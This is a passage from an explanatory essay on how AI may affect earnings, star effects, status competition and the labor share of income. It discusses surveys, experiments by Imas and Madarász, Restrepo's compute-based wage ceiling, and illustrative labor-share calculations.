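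Writers' incomes are similarly uneven. In 2013 the top 5 percent of British authors took 42 percent of all authors' earnings, while the bottom half, who each made £10,432 or less, shared 7 percent, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Bottom 50 per cent of UK authors made less than £10,500*. A 2022 survey by the research center CREATe for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society found median earnings of £7,000 among people who spent at least half their working time writing. CREATe warns that authors' incomes have kept falling. Most of that decline came before AI could write a publishable book.

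In *What the 2025 indie author income survey actually says*, Breed discusses a survey of 1,346 self-published authors, of whom 44 percent earned $100 a month or less and 8 percent earned more than $10,000 a month. Bloggers who started early seem to be doing better than newcomers. In an annual survey described in The Blog Herald's *Is blogging still profitable?* (2026), bloggers with less than five years' experience earned less than the equivalent group had a year earlier, while those with more than ten years earned more. Only 129 bloggers took part, most of them from the organizer's mailing list, courses and paid community.

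Prize lists are a better guide to chess professionals' earnings than any survey, though they leave out income from teaching. The winner of the 2025 World Cup received about 34 times as much prize money as a player who lost in the first round.

### What AI does to stars and to everyone else

AI can help stars reach more people. Songs already find listeners abroad without translation, and Spotify says that within two years of their debut, artists on average get more than half of their royalties from abroad. Automatic dubbing could help comedians and lecturers, whose audiences have to understand the words, find foreign audiences too. A Korean comedian could then reach Americans, but American stars would also compete with her in Korea.

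Digital copies could extend that reach further. A well-known fitness coach might license an AI version of herself that talks to 100,000 subscribers at a time. Subscribers who want advice in a familiar voice might be satisfied, and she would collect income that previously supported hundreds of local coaches. Subscribers who want the coach herself to notice whether they turned up would not get what they were paying for.

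For less famous makers, the greater danger is the number of competitors. *AI生成的书卖不动，却让人类作者更穷了*, from the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026), reports that Columbia University researchers used a detector to check 14,419 novels. Those with more than a quarter of their text from AI made up a fifth of the titles but earned only 11.3 percent of the revenue. Some did very well, including one pen name that took in $1.7 million from eight books, before Amazon's fees. These results are more mixed than the common belief, described by Kalau (2026) in *A study of nearly 15,000 self-published Amazon books*, that AI publishers are getting rich while human authors' sales disappear.

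Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles in the study grew about 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew about ninefold, so revenue per title fell by roughly three-quarters. Some of this fall was inevitable, because old novels stay on sale after most interested readers have bought them. If the count began with books published in early 2023, even a steady rate of publication would have made the catalog 13 times as large by early 2026. Novels with no detectable AI text also earned less per title than they had two years before. The researchers call this "dilution" and present it as an association, without claiming that AI caused it.

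Measures against the flood of uploads can also hurt small makers. Since early 2024, Spotify has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). The money goes to more popular tracks. Each excluded track would have earned only a few dollars, but human beginners lose that money as well as spammers.

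AI could also help small makers by cutting the cost of producing something for a few hundred people. A potter who cannot afford a photographer, a translator and a bookkeeper could use AI for all three jobs and spend more time making pots. Her rivals could do the same, so she would gain most if AI also helped her find customers who had never bought handmade pottery.

### Many small rankings

In *At least you're likable*, the essayist Julia Willemyns thinks that competition for status may divide into many separate fields. She draws on René Girard's idea that people compete most intensely with those close to them, so a chef is unlikely to envy a senator. The internet lets enthusiasts for marble racing or flag design find each other around the world. She expects cheap AI production to multiply such groups, each with its own idea of excellence, so nobody would have to succeed in a single ranking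 of everyone.

This could give many more people a chance of being admired, but she does not expect equality within each field. Rosen's model still applies there, so the best reviewer of fountain pens will have a much larger audience than the tenth best.

Small fields also have little money to share. If the town's 1,000 music buyers split evenly into ten groups with different favorites, ten singers find an audience, but each earns only $5,000. To make a living, a singer has to attract fans from many such towns. People have limited time to follow anyone, so new fields take some of their audience from old ones. Willemyns's argument therefore better explains where people might find respect than how they might earn a living.

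She also thinks this economy might be at least as fair as the present one, because social skills are about as heritable as intelligence, and online stars such as MrBeast succeeded without upper-class manners. A reader replied that schools can teach knowledge to millions of people, but nobody knows how to teach charisma or connections on that scale. If so, a child with neither would have fewer ways to get ahead.

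### When a steady labor share hides a change

A few stars can keep the labor share high while other workers stay poor, as the singer did in one version of the island example. It makes little difference to those workers whether the rest of the money goes to pop stars or machine owners, so Trammell, in his Forethought essay, does not consider a labor share kept high by a few entertainers much of an exception to his forecast.

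As Ackerman notes, stars can become rich with little or no starting capital. A poor child could therefore still make a fortune, which would be much harder if all large incomes came from inherited machines. But hardly any poor children would succeed, and the stars' own children would inherit their money.

Earnings are spread much more evenly in personal care. American registered nurses had a median wage of $93,600 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A tenth earned less than $66,030 and a tenth more than $135,320, so a nurse near the top made about twice as much as one near the bottom. The range is narrow partly because even an outstanding nurse can be at only one bedside at a time. Licensing, union contracts and hospital pay scales also help to explain it. Evenly spread pay can still be low. Home health and personal care aides also serve one client at a time, and their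 median wage was $34,900.

Earnings from teaching stay spread among many teachers only where pupils need a teacher's attention. The South Korean English teacher Kim Ki-hoon was earning about $4 million a year by 2013, mostly from recorded lectures that some 150,000 students watched online. The same recordings could serve all of them because they wanted his explanations more than time with him.

AI could also let one person give personal attention to more customers. If software taught most of each hour-long music lesson and the teacher joined for only the last 12 minutes, the town would need eight teachers instead of 40. The other 32 would keep their jobs only if pupils would pay for a human teacher for the whole hour.

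## Does competition for status keep up demand for human work?

A town can train enough music teachers for every child who wants lessons, but it cannot give every child a better teacher than the neighbors' children have. If parents mainly want to outdo the neighbors, they will keep bidding for the best teachers no matter how rich the town becomes. Imas relies partly on such wants because he thinks they will persist after machines make ordinary goods cheap.

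### Why growth cannot satisfy the wish for rank

In 1899 the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* that people accumulate wealth chiefly to rank above those around them. He reasoned that industry might one day produce enough for everyone if people wanted only food and comfort, but that no general rise in wealth can make everyone richer than everyone else. A person who pulls ahead also soon gets used to it and wants a bigger lead.

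The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional good* in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Economists now mostly use it for a good that people value for how it ranks them against others, so not everyone can have it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch instead meant any scarce thing whose supply can hardly grow without spoiling it. An old painting qualifies because the painter is dead, and a quiet suburb because more houses would make it less quiet. Someone who wants a stretch of seashore only for swimming still has to outbid everyone else who wants to swim there, so getting richer won't help him if they get richer too.

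Human service is scarce in a similar way. In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod listed mansions that need a large staff among the pleasures that most people could never have. Growth can give every household ten cars, but it can't give every household ten servants, because a couple with ten full-time servants takes up all the working time of five other couples.

Competition for rank might support human work because the money people spend on it can go to workers. Suppose rich families spend $50 million a year on 1,000 butlers, who earn $50,000 each. If the families spend ten times as much and nobody else can become a butler, each butler earns $500,000. If other people can train for the job, the families can hire more butlers instead.

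Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the classic survey on relative position in 1998. They asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000; in the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the lower income, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others. Respondents cared most about relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time.

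*Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (2007) extended this kind of question to possessions, using a random sample of Swedes. Relative position mattered a great deal for income and cars, but much less for leisure and car safety. One likely reason is that neighbors can see a car but not how safe it is. Nobody in either survey had to give up any money, so the answers may overstate or understate what people would sacrifice. People can also compete fiercely over things that machines largely make, such as cars.

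### Paying more because others cannot buy

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, used real money to test whether people want something more when others want it and can't have it. In their first experiment, 118 people in a university laboratory could buy a custom T-shirt, and the researchers measured the most each would pay using the random-price method. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a twelve-sided die and barred the people whose seat numbers came up. Everyone else could still get a shirt, so the barred people were not rivals for a limited stock. The median offer was $2.50 in the ordinary sessions and $5 in the sessions where some people were barred. The average offer was nearly 50 percent higher in the sessions with barred people.

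In the second experiment, 274 people took part in auctions for a shirt. When the experimenter barred two people at random from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60 percent more on average than a full group of six did, although fewer bidders should normally mean lower bids. Barring people could not make the shirt seem rarer, because every auction had only one. When he instead barred those who had said they wanted the shirt least, bids stayed close to the ordinary level.

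The other two experiments took place online among anonymous strangers, who could buy a print of a painting by one of the researchers. In the third experiment, 446 people each learned that one, two or three strangers might lose the chance to buy. Among buyers who knew that these strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average offer rose by 68 cents, from $3.67, as the number of strangers went from one to three. Offers did not rise among buyers who knew that the strangers wanted it no more than they did.

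In the fourth, 100 people each made two offers, one in case everyone could buy and one in case a computer let only 60 of them buy. The median offer was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second. About 53 percent offered more when others might miss out, 25 percent offered the same and 22 percent offered less.

In his essay, Imas describes the subjects as anonymous, but the rough doubling in willingness to pay that he reports comes from the laboratory, where the experimenter barred people in front of the others. In the anonymous fourth experiment, the median rose by 50 percent. It nearly doubled, from $5 to $9, only among those who raised their offers.

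Even a 50 percent rise is large and hard to explain in other ways. Online buyers could not impress strangers who would never know who they were. They also made both offers before learning which case would apply, so they weren't responding to the luck of being chosen. The print was the same in both cases.

Imas and Madarász did not compare human-made goods with machine-made ones, so their experiments don't show whether the excluded good has to be human-made. Machines can mass-produce T-shirts and prints like the ones they used. Companies can also create the same kind of exclusion around a product that involves almost no human work. Google once rationed invitations to Gmail, and the Chinese company OnePlus let a random selection of interested people buy its first phone.

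The art auction run by Imas and Mandel links competition for status to human work, because being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print more than that of an AI-generated one. But if this was only because bidders doubted that an AI picture would remain the only copy, a company could weaken the link by convincing buyers that it would make no more copies.

A taste for exclusion could also make it harder to spread the gains from AI, and Imas's forecast depends on those gains being spread. Imas and Madarász suggest that people enjoy owning things that those just below them cannot afford. They cite survey evidence that people who earn slightly more than the minimum wage are the most opposed to raising it. If Imas and Madarász are right, some voters may resist the redistribution that would let most households pay for human services.

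### Servants, paintings and shares

A rich woman with $10 million a year to spend on outranking her neighbor could hire 100 people at $100,000 each. She could instead buy a painting by a dead artist, or buy shares and compete on the size of her fortune. Only the first option directly pays anyone wages. The painting's seller might use the money to hire servants, but he might also buy another painting.

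Veblen thought servants displayed wealth best when they did nothing useful, because this showed that their master could afford to waste their labor. A servant who produced goods also displayed wealth, but less effectively than a strong footman who only waited on his master. Machines would not threaten a job like the footman's, because nobody needs the work.

Veblen claimed in 1899 that household equipment was already so good that hardly anyone would keep servants except to care for the sick or for the sake of reputation. He surely exaggerated, but if he was even partly right, the later decline of domestic service is discouraging for those who expect competition for status to keep up demand for human work. The decline does not prove that employers stopped wanting servants, since many left for jobs they preferred, but it does suggest that people can compete for rank without servants.

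Veblen explained the prestige of handmade goods in a similar way. Machine-made goods were usually more precise, so small irregularities became a sign that the buyer had paid for hand labor. He pointed out that Ruskin and Morris could treat imperfection as a virtue only because the more perfect goods were cheaper.

On this account, handwork brings prestige because it is expensive. If machines took most jobs and wages collapsed, a hand-carved table might become too cheap to impress anyone. Buyers who loved the carver's work would still want it, but those who wanted to display their wealth would buy something else. Competition for status is therefore least dependable as a source of work when other work is scarce and badly paid.

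### Competing by getting richer

Trammell argues in his Forethought essay that competition for status will probably lower the labor share in the long run. He expects rich people to first bid up the price of everything scarce, including human work. But they can also win status by owning businesses that others admire, such as sports teams, media companies and famous restaurants. He thinks this is partly why Elon Musk bought Twitter and founded SpaceX. In the purest form of this contest, people compete to have the largest fortune.

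Suppose two rivals each start with $1 billion invested in machines that earn 10 percent a year. Anna spends her $100 million return on a staff of 1,000, while Ben reinvests everything. At first, Anna's payroll equals half of their combined return. After 50 years, she still has $1 billion and Ben has about $117 billion, so her payroll equals less than 1 percent of their combined return. Anna wants human service as much as before, but her payroll is a much smaller share because Ben has become so much richer. Trammell thinks two people competing like Ben could in principle drive labor's share of income to zero, once machines can build more machines without human help.

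Some businesses that bring their owners status would still employ people. A football club's owner has to pay players if fans want to watch humans, though much of that money would go to a few stars. The example also depends on Ben never changing his mind. If he decided in year 50 to spend his return as Anna does, he could employ about 117,000 people.

### Who has to be impressed

The best reply to Trammell is that a fortune brings status only if other people know about it and admire it. In Veblen's words, "esteem is awarded only on evidence." What people admire can also change. Veblen writes that fashionable hosts in the 1890s thought candles gave the most pleasing light for dinner, but nobody could have said so thirty years earlier, when candles were, or had recently been, the cheapest light available. If people came to despise hoarding and admire those who supported orchestras or nurses,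 Ben would have a reason to start hiring.

The reply shows that rich people need an audience, but they don't have to pay it. Veblen describes hosts who displayed their wealth by giving lavish feasts for their rivals, who were not paid to attend. In Imas and Madarász's experiments, the people who could not buy the shirt made it more valuable to everyone else, but earned nothing extra for doing so.

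A change in fashion could also hurt workers. Rich people who now compete to hire chefs and tailors might come to prefer private space stations built by robots. The desire for status helps workers only while employing them brings status, and nobody knows how long that would last.

### Esteem without pay

Workers want status too. Veblen observed that working people take pride in a reputation for doing their jobs well, which is often the only way they can compete for status. This pride can survive better machines. A club runner knows that cars are faster, but she still wants to beat the other members and have them notice. Millions of amateurs play chess for similar reasons.

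These contests can give people a purpose and the respect of others, but they rarely provide an income. The runner pays to enter a race, and most of the people who cheer for her are friends who came for free. If machines did most of the work and everyone had enough to live on, hobbies like hers could flourish while the labor share fell to almost zero.

The wish for esteem can even lower pay. A bar owner who can choose among twenty singers willing to perform for the applause has little reason to pay any of them well. A guaranteed income would let more people sing for applause. They might be happier, but a singer who needed the money would find it harder to earn a living.

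Other jobs pay a wage but lower the worker's standing. Veblen noted that nearly everyone who had to wear a servant's uniform disliked it, because it marked them as somebody's servant. Serving a person of very high rank could instead be an honor, as it was for a queen's lady-in-waiting. Someone whose job is to display an employer's wealth may therefore gain or lose standing, depending on the employer's rank.

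If paid human work became rare and admired, people might compete for it harder than they do now. Hirsch described how applicants for top jobs spend longer in education as more people compete. Suppose 100 musicians who have each studied for five years apply for ten places in an orchestra. If they all study for another five years to improve their chances, the orchestra may play better, but 90 of them will still not get a place.

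## How much of the economy could this demand support?

Trammell and Imas both start from the present American economy but count different parts of it. In his Forethought essay, Trammell looks at arts, entertainment and recreation, which account for 1.1 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), slightly less than mining at 1.2 percent. Wages in these fields come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Imas counts education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans. That is about a third of the roughly 148 million American jobs that Richmond (2026) covers in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI.

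Neither figure measures how much demand depends on a human doing the work. Trammell's figure leaves out teachers, therapists and waiters, but includes casinos and golf courses, where many customers may not care who does the work. Imas's figure covers everyone these sectors employ, including a hospital's billing clerks as well as its nurses. A more serious problem is that many of the 50 million workers have their jobs because machines cannot yet do the work, and nobody knows how many of those jobs a preference for humans would save.

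### What richer households buy

Imas also uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 survey of household spending. The fifth of households with the highest incomes spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the fifth with the lowest, so any category with a higher ratio took up a larger share of the richer group's budget than of the poorer group's. Imas writes that the ratios are "much larger" for in-person dining, entertainment and education, but gives no figures.

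The result depends heavily on the exact ratios between rich and poor households' spending. Suppose a poor household spends $30,000 a year, including $1,500, or 5 percent, in restaurants, and a rich household spends 4.3 times as much in total, or $129,000. If the rich household spends five times as much in restaurants, that is 5.8 percent of its budget, only slightly more than the poor household's share. If it spends ten times as much, the share is 11.6 percent.

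Even a high ratio would not show how much of the spending is for human contact. A restaurant bill also covers food and rent, and parents may pay university fees mainly to get their children a qualification. Rich households also save a larger share of their income, so as households get richer, a category's share of their spending can rise while its share of their income falls.

### Jobs people would keep for humans

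Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults which jobs AI should do, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated samples of 940 occupations, first considering AI as it was at the time and then AI that did the job better than humans and cost less. They supported automating 30 percent of the occupations in the first case and 58 percent in the second. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports that 12 percent remained off-limits on moral grounds however good the AI was. On a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7, replacing clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while replacing file clerks scored 2.17.

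This 12 percent comes closer than the job counts to measuring a preference that would outlast better machines. But it is a share of occupations, and each occupation counts equally, however many people work in it. The researchers collected 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation, so the result for any single occupation is uncertain. The respondents were also not deciding what to buy. Administrative law judges scored 5.62, though consumers don't hire them, and a parent who finds robot childcare repugnant may still be unable to afford a human nanny.

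*The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 2,609 European occupations by the main reason they need a person. That reason is physical for 49 percent of the occupations, legal or a matter of accountability for 28 percent, and relational for only 9 percent. The other 14 percent have none of these reasons.

The 9 percent probably leaves out many jobs in which people want a human. When several reasons apply, the physical one takes priority, so nurses and midwives do not count as relational even if patients value their company. Richmond also excludes jobs in which customers would only prefer a person. But she says in the American report that relational reasons depend largely on what people want today and could change. She used an AI model, GPT-5.4, to classify the occupations for that report, so the categories are not based on customers' choices.

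### A ceiling on wages

These counts don't measure what the remaining workers would earn. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. If replacing a tutor for an hour takes $15 worth of computing power, nobody will pay the tutor more than $15 an hour. Her wage stays above zero because computing power is still scarce and hiring her frees some of it for other uses.

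In the simplest version of the model, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Workers earn AH in total, so their share of income is H/(Q + H). They receive half of all income if Q equals H, and 1 percent if Q is 99 times H. Their total pay is the same in both cases, but the economy is 50 times as large in the second.

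Restrepo's figures suggest that labor's share of income could take a while to fall. He puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that of all the economy's computers at about 10^21. Replacing eight billion brains would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power as now exists. If computing power doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 16 to 23 years, and the labor share could then be at most half. The share would fall sooner if AI could do a person's job with much less computing power than a brain has. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, which would make the labor share practically zero.

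Even then, many people might keep familiar jobs. Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck work*, such as producing food and energy, from *supplementary work*. The economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of the bottleneck work, or its price rises without limit. It can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which may include hospitality and live performance. Owners of computing power might leave such work to humans because they have better uses for their machines. But wages in these jobs would not rise steadily, since AI would take over the work if people became too expensive.

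Restrepo also calculates that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they earned less, some of them could do better by setting up a separate economy without AI. He acknowledges that the argument fails if workers also need something scarce, such as land, because they would have to compete with AI firms for it. Some workers' wages could also fall even if the total rose.

### When buyers insist on a human

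Restrepo considers the objection that some work needs a human touch, but assumes that enough computing power can make up for its absence. He asks whether parents would insist on a human doctor for a sick child if a machine were far better. Few would, but a parish that wants a human priest for a funeral may not accept a machine, however much computing power it uses. Restrepo's ceiling on wages does not apply to such work.

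Most buyers would probably pay extra for a human, but only up to a limit. If a machine gives piano lessons for $5 each and a pupil would pay $20 more for an equally good human teacher, the teacher can charge at most $25. As the machine's price falls toward zero, the most she can charge falls toward $20. If the machine also becomes a better teacher than she is, the pupil may not pay extra for her.

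Human teachers can keep their share of income only if their prices rise with everyone else's income. Suppose lessons account for 10 percent of all income, and the economy grows tenfold while the number of lessons stays the same. If the price of a lesson rises from $25 to $250, teachers keep their share. If it rises to only $50, they earn twice as much, but their share falls to 2 percent.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that goods valued for status, provenance or human connection will become more expensive relative to what machines can make. Their share of the economy may not grow, however, because people may buy fewer of them. If human-cooked dinners double in price and people buy 60 percent fewer, total spending on them falls by 20 percent.

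### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying three numbers gives a rough estimate of how large the labor share could be if people did only the work for which buyers insisted on a human. The numbers are the relational sector's share of all spending, the fraction of that spending for which buyers insist on a human, and the fraction of this human-only spending that goes to workers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
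|---|---|---|---|
| Sector's share of all spending | 1.1% | 30% | 50% |
| Part for which buyers insist on a human | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Part of that money paid to workers | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| **Labor share** | **0.3%** | **7.2%** | **28%** |
| Jobs at today's average pay | 0.7 million | 18 million | 69 million |
| Labor share after the machine economy grows tenfold | 0.03% | 0.8% | 4.4% |

These are assumptions, and the middle case is not necessarily the most likely. The low case uses Trammell's figure for arts, entertainment and recreation, where wages are now about half of the total. The middle case rounds Imas's figure of a third of all jobs down to 30 percent and uses it as a rough guide to the sector's share of spending. It assumes that buyers insist on a human for 40 percent of that spending. This comes to 12 percent of all spending, which matches the share of occupations that Friis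 and Riley found to be off-limits. The high case assumes that the sector grows to half of all spending and that buyers insist on a human for most of what it sells.

The job figures are for an economy of today's size, in which about 148 million jobs account for roughly 60 percent of income. They leave out people who keep their jobs because the law requires a human or because machines are too expensive.

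The calculation also works in reverse. Imas told Patel that individual economists' forecasts are not very useful because they disagree in every direction, and suggested starting from an outcome and working out what would have to be true to produce it. If workers received 70 percent of what customers paid, keeping the labor share at 60 percent would require buyers to insist on a human for about 86 percent of everything they bought. A labor share of 30 percent would require them to do so for about 43 percent. If they insisted on a human for only 12 percent, the labor share could not exceed 12 percent, even if workers received everything customers paid for those purchases.

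### If the machine economy grows tenfold

In the middle case, $12 of every $100 in the economy buys services from humans, and $7.20 of that reaches workers. The other $88 is the machine economy. If the machine economy grows to $880 while people still spend $12 on human services, the workers' $7.20 is 0.8 percent of the new total.

Even in the high case, the labor share falls from 28 percent to 4.4 percent. Trammell argues that if the labor share settled below 5 percent, the effects on inheritance and on who holds influence over the future would be much the same as if it fell to zero. The workers would still earn as much as before.

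Imas would reject the assumption that spending on human services stays fixed, because he expects people to spend more on them as they get richer. The middle case gives very different results depending on how much more they spend:

| Growth in spending on human services | Labor share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Threefold | 2.4% |
| Tenfold | 7.2% |
| Twentyfold | 12.9% |

A tenfold increase could come from employing five times as many people at twice the pay. That would take the middle case from 18 million jobs to nearly 90 million, well over half the jobs Americans now hold. The number of workers could not keep growing like this for long, so any further increase would have to come mostly from higher pay, and customers would have to be willing to pay far more for an hour of someone's time than they do now.

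### The survey Imas wants

The least certain number in the calculation is the share of spending for which buyers would insist on a human. Imas told Patel that economists need "a Manhattan Project for data", because they do not know how strongly demand for most services responds to price. He also complained that O*NET, the US database of the tasks in each job, is poor and rarely updated.

He proposes using *conjoint analysis*, a method from market research, to price the same service with and without a human at each task. Participants choose between versions of a product that differ in features and price, and researchers work out from these choices how much each feature is worth. One version of a doctor's visit might use a human only to explain the diagnosis, and another only to fill in the insurance forms. Patients would probably pay more for the first than for a fully automated visit, but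 no more for the second.

Suppose 100 patients can have a fully automated visit for $20 or pay $50 for one in which a doctor explains the diagnosis. If 40 choose the doctor, 40 percent of patients value her involvement at $30 or more. If the price with a doctor rises to $80, perhaps only 15 will choose that visit. The total extra that patients pay to have a doctor then falls from $1,200 to $900.

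The number of buyers who insist on a human therefore depends on what a human costs. The calculation above assumes the two are independent, but high wages could reduce the demand that supports them. A survey would have to test several prices for each task to measure how quickly demand for human work falls as its price rises.

Such a study would also have to include people with very different incomes, because the size of the sector depends on how the human premium changes as people get richer. Following the same people before and after a large rise in income would be better still, since the rich may differ from the poor in other ways. Real purchases would be more reliable than survey answers, because ratings predicted payments poorly in the experiment with the unfinished story.

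Researchers would need to repeat the survey as people got used to AI. Imas is unsure whether the preference for humans will last, but he suggested to Patel that natural selection could strengthen it, because people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Even if Imas is right, selection would take many generations to strengthen the preference, and AI could change the economy within a single generation.

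No survey can measure demand for products that do not exist yet. Patel's example is a drug, made entirely by AI, that keeps improving people's health. Patients can say today how much more they would pay for a human doctor than for a machine, but they cannot say how much of that money they would rather spend on such a drug.
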